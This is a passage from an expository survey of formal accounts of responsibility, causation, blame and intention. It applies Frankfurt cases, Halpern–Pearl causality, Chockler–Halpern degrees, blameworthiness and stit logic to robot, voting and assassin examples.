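An agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility by using a best-effort strategy, meaning one that no other strategy strictly dominates. At least one such strategy always exists. Both of the robot's options for the plant are best-effort. Watering it twice would not be, because that fails whatever the weather, while not watering succeeds if it rains once. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that inexcusable passive responsibility is the most useful notion for an agent evaluating its own strategies. But the coordination result does not hold for this notion. Suppose two robots meet in a hallway, neither can stop, and they collide if both swerve toward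 the same wall. Swerving toward either wall is a best-effort strategy, so the robots can collide without either being inexcusably responsible.

How hard it is to check for responsibility depends mainly on how one writes the problem down. In Shi's setting, checking takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree multiplied by the length of the formula, but 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row already produce a tree with over a million end points. Parker and colleagues use a more compact description of actions and their effects, and prove that attributing or anticipating passive responsibility is NP-complete. So one can quickly confirm that a proposed alternative plan would have avoided the harm, but no known method finds such a plan quickly in every case.

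De Giacomo and colleagues describe both the outcome and the environment in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a language for statements such as "the robot never enters the ward before it has cleaned its wheels". The worst-case time to check for inexcusable responsibility grows doubly exponentially with the length of either description, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. For ordinary passive responsibility, the growth is doubly exponential only in the description of the environment. In the description of the outcome, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially, though the time may still be exponential. In both cases, the time grows polynomially with the size of the agent's strategy and the length of the record.

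In practice, then, a long log is a much smaller obstacle than a long list of assumptions about the environment. Designing a strategy that avoids passive or inexcusable responsibility is also doubly exponential. These are worst-case results, and typical inputs may be much easier. Parker and colleagues outline how existing planning software could do some of the checks, but leave a full implementation to future work.

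### Frankfurt's objection

Frankfurt formulated the principle that responsibility requires having been able to do otherwise in order to reject it. In one version of the counterexample, Jones poisons Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and would have made Jones shoot Smith if Jones had not gone through with the poisoning. As it happens, Jones needs no prompting and Black does nothing. The argument can be set out in five steps:

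1. Jones killed Smith on his own initiative, and Black played no part in it.
2. If Jones had held back, Black would have made him kill Smith anyway, so Jones could not have avoided killing Smith.
3. Black's readiness to step in made no difference to what Jones did or why, so it makes no difference to whether Jones is responsible.
4. If Black had not existed, Jones would have been responsible.
5. Therefore Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise.

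Under the three clauses, Jones alone is not responsible for Smith's death, because he had no strategy that would have prevented it. Jones and Black are responsible as a pair, since Smith would have lived if both had held back. The definition treats the poisoner and the bystander alike. The same problem arises without a bystander who has unusual powers. In an example Beckers uses, two assassins shoot a victim at exactly the same moment, and each bullet is fatal. Neither assassin alone could have prevented the death, yet Beckers considers each clearly responsible.

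Some philosophers reject step 2 because Jones could at least have refrained from killing Smith on his own initiative, even if Black would then have forced him to do it. This is true, but it saves the principle only for the narrower outcome "Jones killed Smith unprompted", and Jones seems responsible for the death too. David Widerker and Robert Kane ask how Black could know in time that Jones was going to hold back. If some earlier sign settles what Jones will do, his choice was already determined, and people who think determinism excludes responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If nothing settles it, Jones could still have decided otherwise before Black stepped in. Whatever its merits for people, this reply has little force for robots, because a supervisor program can intercept a command to look before it reaches the wheels and replace it with a command to rush. A robot that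 rushes without such a supervisor intervening is in Jones's position.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in effect reject step 3. In their view, if it was certain that Black would want to step in and would succeed, Jones has no blameworthiness for Smith's death, even though he caused and intended it. The less likely Black was to succeed, the more blameworthy Jones is. At the corner, if there was a 0.9 probability that the supervisor would have blocked an attempt to look, trying to look would have lowered the risk to someone known to be there by only 0.1. They support their view with the example of an election in which Jones votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. It seems reasonable not to blame Jones for the result, but the example may appeal partly because voting, unlike poisoning, is innocent in itself.

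*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends the need for alternatives in the different case of Martin Luther, who supposedly could do no other. It argues that Luther could have acted otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. This is a good answer about Luther, but it does not help with Jones, because Black would have prevailed whatever Jones valued.

The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and base responsibility on what actually happened. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process that produced the action was the agent's own and responsive to reasons. Beckers asks whether the action caused the outcome, and adds a condition about what the agent believed. Either approach can explain why Jones's responsibility does not depend on Black.

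Causation cannot simply replace the ability to prevent an outcome, though. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) contrasts a prison guard who loads the gun that another guard uses to shoot an inmate with a doctor whose absence results in a patient's death. Loading the gun is an actual cause of the inmate's death. In the paper's framework, doing nothing is never an actual cause, so the doctor's responsibility has to come from the choice to stay away. Frankfurt's argument therefore counts against treating the ability to prevent an outcome as necessary for responsibility, but that ability can still be one ground among others.

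## Causing it, and by how much

By the simplest test, which lawyers call the but-for test, an act caused φ if φ would not have happened without it. The test works in the corner example. If the robot rushes into someone, the rush caused the injury, because looking would have prevented it.

The but-for test fails when two sufficient causes act at once. Suppose two robots rush at a person from opposite sides and, unlike in the earlier example, either would injure the person by itself. If the first robot had looked, the second would still have caused an injury, and vice versa, so the test implies that neither rush caused the injury. The same problem arises when two assassins fire at the same moment. Gerstenberg and Lagnado describe the result in *Attributing Responsibility* (2013) as "a dead person and no one is responsible".

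The test also fails when one cause takes effect before another can. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw clearly broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl relaxed the but-for test. In their definition, an act can be an actual cause of φ even if φ did not depend on it, provided φ would have depended on it in a suitably altered situation. Most of the definition concerns which alterations are suitable. There are three versions. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the original one, from 2001, under which X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three clauses:

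- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: One can divide the variables into a group Z, which contains X and whatever carries its influence to φ, and a group W, which contains the rest. One can then find a value x′ for X and values w′ for W such that (a) φ is false when X = x′ and W = w′, and (b) φ is true when X = x and W = w′, and stays true if one resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
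- AC3: No smaller part of X = x meets AC2.

AC2(a) is the but-for test applied to an altered situation, called a contingency. AC2(b) requires that the alteration did not itself create or destroy the outcome. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to the cause, such as the sneeze in "Suzy threw and sneezed".

In the contingency where the second robot looks, whether there is an injury depends on whether the first robot rushes, so the first robot's rush is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second robot's rush is also a cause.

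The model of the bottle has to record which rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. If we suppose that Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws, so her throw satisfies AC2. If we suppose instead that Suzy does not throw, Billy's throw satisfies AC2(a). But AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even when we reset "Billy's rock hits" to false, its actual value. Nothing then hits the bottle, so Billy's throw is not a cause. If the model leaves out which rock hits, the two throws are symmetric and both count as causes.

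*Causality and Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems* (Dastani, 2025) sets out the latest version, in which a contingency may only hold variables at the values they actually had. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because one can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. But neither robot's rush is now a cause by itself. Each is part of a single cause made up of both rushes.

### Degree of responsibility

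Causation is all or nothing, so it cannot distinguish a voter in a landslide from a voter in a close race. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of an act for φ as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables one has to change to make the act decisive. If the act is not a cause, its degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. For one voter to be decisive, the other ten must split 5–5, so five of them have to change their votes. Then k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each voter in the majority is already decisive, so k = 0 and their degree is 1.

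| Result | Votes to change (k) | Degree of each winning voter | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 8/3 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

As the last column shows, the degrees do not add up to a fixed total. Two robots each have degree 1/2 if either robot alone would have injured the person, and degree 1 if the injury needed both. Dividing a fixed total between them requires another method, such as the Shapley value from game theory.

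American tort law does not follow these degrees of responsibility. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle simultaneously and either would have broken it, each has degree 1/2, but the owner can recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The measure may be more useful to an engineer than to a court, since a component has degree 1 for a system's success if the system would fail without it.

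The degree also depends heavily on the choice of model. If the modeler represents ten of the eleven voters as a single bloc, one change to the bloc can make the remaining voter decisive, and that voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Suzy's degree is 1 if the modeler can hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, because her throw is then decisive without any change. But that requires a perfectly aimed rock to miss. If the modeler rules this out, Suzy's throw is decisive only after one change, that Billy does not throw, and her degree is 1/2.

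Chockler and Halpern also consider a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They put both people's degrees of responsibility at 1/2 and suggest weighting the variables so that the person with the larger load gets a higher degree. But by their own definition both degrees should be 1, because the porch would have held without either load. Weighting makes no difference here, since no other variable has to change for the collapse to depend on each load. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds, either load would be enough to collapse it, and weighting would give degrees of 0.9 and 0.1.

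Computing the degree can be slow in large models. Checking whether something is a cause is NP-complete even if every variable has only two values. Finding the degree takes a series of similarly hard checks, though the number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends instead on what the agent thought possible before it acted. It is the act's expected degree of responsibility, meaning the average across the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by their probabilities.

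They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. But each has the same degree of blame, 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

If the robot rushes around the corner, its degree of responsibility for an injury is 1 if a person is there and 0 if not. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Degree of blame avoids two weaknesses of active and counterfactual responsibility, because it does not depend on luck and it falls to one in a million if the risk does.

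After an injury, however, the robot knows that someone was there, so its degree of blame relative to that knowledge is 1. Whether blame is measured before or after the fact can change how much someone has to pay. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300. Before the fact, Joe's degree of blame is 0.1, which corresponds to an expected cost of $30. Once Glenn has a cold, the probability that the spraying made the difference is 1/3, so Joe's degree of blame rises to 1/3, which corresponds to $100.

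One can also calculate the degree of blame from the beliefs the agent should have had. Suppose a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug without knowing that it can kill such patients. The degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The definition works with either set of beliefs but does not determine which one to use.

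A more serious problem arises when several agents take the same risk. If two robots each know that the other will rush, and either alone would injure anyone there, each has a degree of blame of 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. A robot can thus halve its blame by rushing alongside another, without being any more careful. The degree of blame also leaves out what the agent would have given up by acting otherwise, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness takes into account.

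### How people judge shared outcomes

In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum tested the formula 1/(k + 1) on 208 people. Each participant read roughly 17 of 170 scenarios in which a committee of three or five members voted on a policy, then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible particular members were for the result. Ratings rose as members came closer to being decisive, however many votes the policy needed to pass. But members with the same degree did not all get the same rating. Participants held members more responsible for voting against their own party or against the rest of the committee.

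*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) separated these two influences. In the first experiment, people rated how important and how surprising each vote was, and these ratings accurately predicted the judgments of responsibility in the second. Importance mattered more for responsibility, and surprise mattered more for judgments of wrongdoing. How close a vote is to being decisive also matters when money is at stake. Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) had five voters decide one after another how to divide money between themselves and five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter. On the whole, the recipients responded to how a person had voted and whether the vote was decisive, but not to who had voted first, though individual recipients differed considerably.

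The formula sometimes ranks cases in the opposite order from people's judgments. Suppose both members of a two-person team fail at their tasks. If one success would have been enough, each member was decisive and has degree 1. If the team needed two successes, each has degree 1/2. Yet in earlier experiments reviewed by Gerstenberg and colleagues, people held members more responsible when the team had needed both successes. Gerstenberg and colleagues propose that people also consider how critical each person was beforehand, meaning how much the team's chances depended on that person's success.

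The formula also ignores the order of events. Gerstenberg and Lagnado describe an experiment in which Jones and Cooper each toss a coin and win $1,000 apiece if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. A different result from either would have won the money, so the formula gives both degree 1. But 92% of participants said that Jones would blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones. One explanation is that Jones's toss left their chance of winning at 50%, while Cooper's reduced it to zero.

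The formula therefore captures one thing people care about, but it does not predict their judgments by itself. That is a problem for describing ordinary blame, though less so for measuring how close an act came to being decisive.

### Acting over many steps

A delivery robot makes a long series of choices, sees only part of its surroundings, and responds to what others do. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies agents of this kind. At each step, every agent receives a partial observation, updates its information state (everything its choice depends on), and acts. To work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, the paper treats all randomness as drawn in advance. One can then change an action, keep the same random draws, and run the episode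 again. The result depends partly on the causal model, because different models can fit the same probabilities and still give different answers about what would have happened.

They argue that a definition of cause should have two properties. The but-for test lacks the first, and the latest Halpern–Pearl version lacks both.

Under the first property, counterfactual eligibility, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the altered episode, where the outcome is avoided. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and always does so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action would not save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. The victim survives only if the assassin does nothing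 at both chances. The but-for test, applied to sets of actions, therefore counts doing nothing at the second chance as part of the cause of death. Counterfactual eligibility excludes it, since the assassin did nothing only because the water was already poisoned.

The second property requires a cause and its contingency to be minimal when taken together. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under the latest Halpern–Pearl version, the bodyguard's choice is a cause, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote. The assassin's choice is already a cause without any contingency,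 so the second property excludes the bodyguard's choice.

The paper's own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that would have to be changed or held fixed to avoid the outcome. Of these, the actions whose information state stays the same in the altered episode form the cause, and the rest form the contingency. In the first example, the cause is the first poisoning, and in the second it is the assassin's choice of the wine.

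The definition also gives a plausible result for Frankfurt's example, in which Jones poisons Smith while Black stands ready to intervene if Jones does not. Smith survives only if Jones holds back and Black stays idle. Black would have known that Jones was holding back, so Black's idleness is a contingency and Jones's poisoning is the only cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also revise the degree of responsibility. Under the Chockler–Halpern formula, an assassin who would have used only the first chance has degree 1, but one determined to use the second if necessary has degree 1/2. Greater determination should not reduce responsibility, so they leave an agent's own actions out of the count of contingencies, which gives both assassins degree 1. They also take a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, instead of using only the one that gives the agent the highest degree. A cause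 that doesn't involve the agent counts as 0, so the degree also reflects how many of the causes do.

The experiments used a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which two teams of two players bid cards for prizes and the higher total wins each round. The aim was to find the actions that caused one team's failure to win in each of 250 games, 50 for each deck size from four to eight cards. With six cards, the two teammates take 12 actions between them, and most games had at least 13 causes. By the standard of counterfactual eligibility, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly included two or more actions in at least half of these games, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more. Typically, at least four of the Halpern–Pearl causes also failed the minimality requirement. The largest total change in the teammates' degrees of responsibility from correcting such violations was between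 50% and 112%, depending on the formula.

These figures show how often the definitions disagree and how much the disagreement can matter, but not which definition is right. The case for the new definition rests on the poisoning examples. The method also assumes that one knows every agent's policy and the outcome of every random event, and the experiments used exhaustive search on small games. An investigator with a real robot's log would usually lack that knowledge and face a problem too large to search exhaustively.

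### The desert traveller

Judging an agent by whether it caused an outcome can give the opposite verdict from judging it by whether it could have prevented that outcome. In a puzzle that goes back to the legal scholar James McLaughlin in the 1920s, a traveller is about to cross a desert. One enemy poisons the water in the traveller's canteen. A second enemy later empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst.

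Dastani applies the three clauses of counterfactual responsibility to the traveller's death. The first enemy could not have saved the traveller alone, because the second could still have emptied the canteen. By the time the second enemy acted, the water was poisoned, so leaving it in the canteen would not have helped. Together, they could have saved the traveller by leaving the canteen alone. The pair is therefore responsible, but neither enemy is individually.

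Which enemy caused the death depends on the model. If the model contains only the poisoning, the emptying and the death, the case resembles the two robots, and under the original Halpern–Pearl version each enemy is a cause with degree 1/2. If the model also records how the traveller died, emptying the canteen leads to death by thirst, and poison kills only if the water is still there to drink. The case then has the same structure as the bottle example, with the second enemy in Suzy's place and the first in Billy's, so only the emptying is a cause. Crocker (2016) reaches a similar verdict on a version in which the second enemy steals the poisoned water, and argues that the poisoner can be liable for at most an attempt.

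The best argument that taking away poisoned water can cause a death is that the traveller died of thirst, and was thirsty because the canteen was empty. This argument does not carry over to McLaughlin's original version, quoted by Talbert, in which the first enemy secretly replaces the water with salt and the second steals the keg. The thief took no water, so it is more natural to say that the first enemy caused the death. *Probabilistic cause and the thirsty traveler* discusses another version, in which the first enemy empties the canteen and the second throws it away. It concludes that neither act is a cause but the two together are, which mirrors the preventive verdict.

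*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution* (Karimian, 2025) defines both kinds of responsibility in one framework. A group is causally responsible if every member made a move in the same minimal chain of causes. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else kept to their strategies. It has combined responsibility if it meets both conditions.

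In Karimian's example, two killers each put half a lethal dose in a drink and a waiter serves it. A guard could step in but does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, the second killer would have. The outcome is an attempted murder. The first three rows of the table give Karimian's verdicts, and the other rows apply the same definitions to the poisoned canteen.

| | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Combined |
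|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
| The guard | No | Yes | No |
| The enemy who poisons the water | No | No | No |
| The enemy who empties the canteen | Yes | No | No |
| The two enemies together | No | Yes | No |

Nobody has combined responsibility for the traveller's death, alone or as part of a group. The second enemy caused the death but could not have prevented it. The two enemies together could have prevented it, but they did not cause it as a group because the poison played no part. A definition that requires both conditions would clear both enemies even though each tried to kill the traveller, which is a good reason to treat causing and failing to prevent as separate grounds for responsibility.

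Karimian sees the waiter as an innocent bystander. The combined definition also clears her, but only because the second killer was ready to serve the drink. It would clear her even if she had known about the poison. Without the second killer's backup plan, she would have combined responsibility even if she had known nothing. Her innocence depends on what she knew, which none of these definitions takes into account.

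## What the agent believed and intended

A definition has to take account of the agent's beliefs to tell an innocent waiter from an accomplice, and of the agent's aims to tell someone who wants a death from someone who only foresees one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a degree of blameworthiness to account for beliefs and a definition of intention to account for aims.

### Degree of blameworthiness

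The measure starts from how much likelier an act made the outcome. Let Pr(φ | a) be the probability, by the agent's beliefs before acting, that φ results if the agent does a. For an act a and an alternative a′,

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a′)).

This difference is not enough by itself. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. The difference is 1, yet few people would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore discount it by the extra cost of the alternative:

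db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

Here c(a) is the expected cost of the act to the agent, such as time, effort or danger, and N is a constant larger than the cost of any available act. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ is the highest value of db over all the alternatives.

At the corner, rushing injures someone with probability 0.1 and looking injures no one, so δ = 0.1. Looking costs 1 unit more than rushing. With N = 100, the degree of blameworthiness for rushing is 0.1 × 99/100 = 0.099. The degree for looking is 0, because no alternative is safer. If the robot knew that someone was there, the degree for rushing would be 0.99.

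Like Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the degree of blameworthiness does not require an injury to have happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate components of moral responsibility because they think it is unclear how to combine them.

The degree is always relative to a particular outcome. In one of their examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with probability only 0.2. An agent who does nothing has degree 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

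### Who sets N

The larger N is, the less the agent's costs reduce its blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation. N can determine which alternative the agent's blameworthiness is based on. Suppose the robot could also slow down, which would cost 0.2 units and leave a 0.02 risk of injury.

| Alternative to rushing | δ | Extra cost | db if N = 100 | db if N = 2 |
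|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look first | 0.1 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.05 |
| Slow down | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.072 |

The robot's degree is 0.099 when N = 100, because it could have looked, and 0.072 when N = 2, because it could have slowed down.

If looking is the only alternative, N = 1.01 reduces the degree to about 0.001. A manufacturer that could choose N after an accident could excuse almost anything, so someone else should set N beforehand. N should also increase with the seriousness of the outcome, because nothing else in the formula does. With N = 100, rushing would have degree 0.099 even if the worst possible result were a scuffed shoe. It is reasonable to set N equal to the loss from an injury, as in the corner case.

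The costs also need an outside standard. They come from the agent's own utilities, so an agent's selfishness could excuse it. For example, a robot that valued a unit of time at 90 would have a degree of only 0.1 × 10/100 = 0.01.

An act can have a positive degree of blameworthiness without being wrong. If the risk at the corner were one in a thousand, rushing would have an expected loss of 0.1 and looking a loss of 1, so rushing would be the better choice, but its degree of blameworthiness would still be 0.00099. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that other people might call this measure "responsibility" instead.

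The measure also works poorly for groups. The two robots that halved their degree of blame to 0.05 by rushing together have degree 0 under this measure, because each knows that looking would not lower the risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Treated as a single agent, the fishermen have a degree close to 1, because together they could have fished less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame among its members with Chockler and Halpern's measures, but leave the method for future work.

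### What an agent intends

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. An agent can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. An agent who pulls the lever has a high degree of blameworthiness for the man's death, but was trying to save the five.

Roughly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the outcome been the same whatever it did. They test this by fixing a set of outcomes at the values the act would give them and comparing the act with its alternatives again. If some alternative is now at least as good as the act, and no smaller set has this effect, the agent intends to affect those outcomes. It intends the best result for them that it considers possible. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, and therefore intends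 the patient to live, even if the patient dies.

The test uses sets because an agent may have several aims. Louis wants Rufus and Sibella dead, so he plants a bomb where they are having lunch. If Rufus was going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He loses his reason to plant it only if both would die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

A robot with the losses in the corner table would look first, since that has the higher expected utility. If it rushed anyway, the rush would not count as an intended action. If the robot instead cares only about time, its utility is −T, so rushing gives 0 and looking gives −1. If no time would be lost either way, looking would be as good as rushing, so this robot intends to save time. If any injury from rushing were going to happen anyway, looking would still be worse by 1, so the robot does not intend the injury.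 The result is the same if it knows that someone is there, because a side effect that is foreseen but unwanted is unintended, even when it is certain.

The basic trolley case works the same way. The agent would have no reason to pull the lever if the five were going to survive anyway, but would still pull it if the one man were going to die anyway. The agent therefore intends to save the five but not to kill the man.

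In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only if it hits the man. People typically find pulling the lever less permissible here. Whether the agent intends the man's death depends on the variables in the model. If the model has separate variables for the collision, the man's death and the trolley's stopping, the agent intends the collision but not the death. If it treats the collision and the death as one event, the agent intends the death, because the death is then what stops the trolley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the simpler model appropriate for an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. But a robber who shoots a guard could exploit this dependence on the model by claiming to have intended only that the bullet stop the guard, not that the guard die.

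Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the choice is compared with. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job.

### Direct and oblique intent

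Criminal law treats some unwanted side effects as intended. Someone plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing the passengers will die if it explodes. Under the counterfactual test, the bomber does not intend the deaths, because the bomber would have planted the bomb even if the passengers were sure to survive. Ashton instead draws on legal sources to define two forms of intent.

An agent directly intends a result x by doing a if:

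- it could have done something else;
- it is able to observe or infer x;
- it can foresee that a may cause x;
- it aims at x, or some other available act was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause x.

Ashton calls the second half of the last condition implicit aim, and it reflects how courts infer aims from conduct. A person who points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires can hardly deny aiming to harm them. At the corner, however, the robot rushed when looking was less likely to cause an injury, so under this definition it directly intends the injury even if it only wanted to save time. By this standard, anyone who knowingly takes an avoidable risk intends the harm, and recklessness is no longer a lesser fault. The definition would be better without implicit aim, which could instead be treated as evidence of an actual aim.

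An agent obliquely intends a result x if it intends some other result y and believes that x is almost certain to follow, either from its act alone or from the act together with y. The second condition matters when the act may fail. Suppose someone plants a bomb on a plane to destroy it and collect the insurance money, and the bomb has a 0.2 probability of exploding. Deaths are far from certain when the bomber plants it, but they are almost certain if the plane is destroyed. Because the bomber intends to destroy the plane, the bomber obliquely intends the deaths. This would be true even if the police had secretly supplied a fake bomb, because only the bomber's own beliefs count.

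| At the corner | Intended, by the counterfactual test | Directly intended, under Ashton's definition | Obliquely intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes to save time, risk 0.1 | No | Yes, through implicit aim | No |
| Rushes to save time, knows someone is there | No | Yes, through implicit aim | Yes |
| Rushes in order to injure, risk 0.1 | Yes | Yes | No |

Without implicit aim, Ashton's two forms of intent together give sensible results in all three rows. The robot that merely takes a risk does not intend the injury, and the other two do. Aiming to injure counts as intent even though success is unlikely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test also counts it as intent, although they say "hopes" is often a better word when success is unlikely.

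Ashton also defines ulterior intent, which concerns what an agent is committed to doing in the future. If a company deploys a robot with a fixed policy of rushing even when it detects a person, the robot obliquely intends to injure people it has not yet met, on the condition that it detects them. Ashton compares this to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report* and warns that a fixed policy might count as an attempted crime from the day of deployment.

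### Combining causes with beliefs

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), Braham and Van Hees hold an agent responsible for an outcome if it chose its act, the act caused the outcome, and another act had a higher avoidance potential, which is roughly the probability that an act will not cause the outcome. The third condition is meant to capture the idea that one could reasonably have demanded that the agent act otherwise.

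The paper uses the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test for causation, which counts something as a cause if it is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions that actually held. If two assassins fire at the same moment and either shot is sufficient by itself to kill the victim, each shot is a cause.

Beckers objects that their version covers only direct causes, so it cannot handle cases like Suzy and Billy's, in which the first assassin's bullet kills the victim before the second's can. Linking direct causes into chains solves that problem, but if the first assassin holds fire and the second kills the victim, it makes holding fire a cause of the death, since the second bullet hits partly because no earlier bullet did.

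Beckers's counterfactual NESS test (CNESS) adds the condition that some alternative would not have caused the outcome through the same steps or a subset of them. Holding fire fails this condition because shooting would have caused the death through a subset of the same steps.

Under Beckers's definition, an agent is responsible for φ if its act caused φ by the CNESS test and the agent believed that some alternative would have either

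- made φ less likely, or
- left φ equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent's own act would cause φ.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not define responsibility as a whole. For comparison, Beckers constructs a definition from their components, which requires the act to be part of a cause under the latest Halpern–Pearl definition and an alternative to have made φ less likely. All three accounts hold the robot responsible if it rushes into someone. They disagree about four other cases:

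- **Certain death:** Two assassins fire at once, and each was sure that the other would.
- **The bomb:** An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that an accomplice will turn on switch 1, which sets off a bomb. The assassin turns on switch 2, which makes the explosion certain. The accomplice leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.
- **The loader:** A loads B's gun, expecting B to shoot a prisoner. B does not shoot, so C shoots the prisoner with another gun.
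- **The gang:** A leader orders a gang to join in a killing. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have been enough.

| Is this agent responsible? | Braham and Van Hees | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either assassin, when death was certain | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assassin who turned on switch 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The person who loaded the unused gun | No | Yes | No |
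| A gang member who obeyed | Yes | No | Yes |

These verdicts apply to Beckers's reconstructions of the other two accounts. The bomb is the least obvious case. It has an extra detonator that works only if switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, so if the accomplice turns on switch 1, leaving switch 2 off helps to cause the explosion. The assassin has a 0.6 probability of causing the explosion by leaving switch 2 off, and only 0.4 by turning it on, because turning it on contributes nothing if switch 1 is on. By turning it on, the assassin minimized the probability of causing the explosion but raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Beckers reasonably concludes that making the outcome more likely matters more than making it more likely that one causes it.

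Beckers's verdicts are the most plausible in all four cases, but the definition has a gap. Suppose an assassin's shot kills with probability 0.99, and a colleague will certainly kill the victim if the assassin holds back. The assassin shoots and kills. Holding back would have made the death slightly more likely, so neither option in the belief condition applies, and the assassin is not responsible under the definition. If the colleague's chance were also 0.99, the assassin would be responsible, but such a small difference should not decide whether the assassin is responsible.

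Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is the increase in the probability of φ plus α times the increase in the probability of causing φ. The definition does not specify the weight α. The robot's degree of responsibility is 0.1 + 0.1α if someone was injured at the corner and 0 if nobody was hurt, whereas its degree of blameworthiness is 0.099 in both cases. Beckers leaves the cost of the alternatives out of the degree of responsibility because he considers it relevant only to blame.

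### Three modes of responsibility

Stit logic can express similar distinctions without probabilities. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) gives a short formula for each of the three modes of responsibility. These modes derive from Broersen's earlier analysis of the guilty mind. The formula I_a φ means that agent a intends to realize φ.

| Mode | Formula | Meaning |
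|---|---|---|
| Causal | [a stit]φ | a saw to it that φ |
| Informational | K_a[a stit]φ | a knowingly saw to it that φ |
| Motivational | I_a[a stit]φ | a intentionally saw to it that φ |

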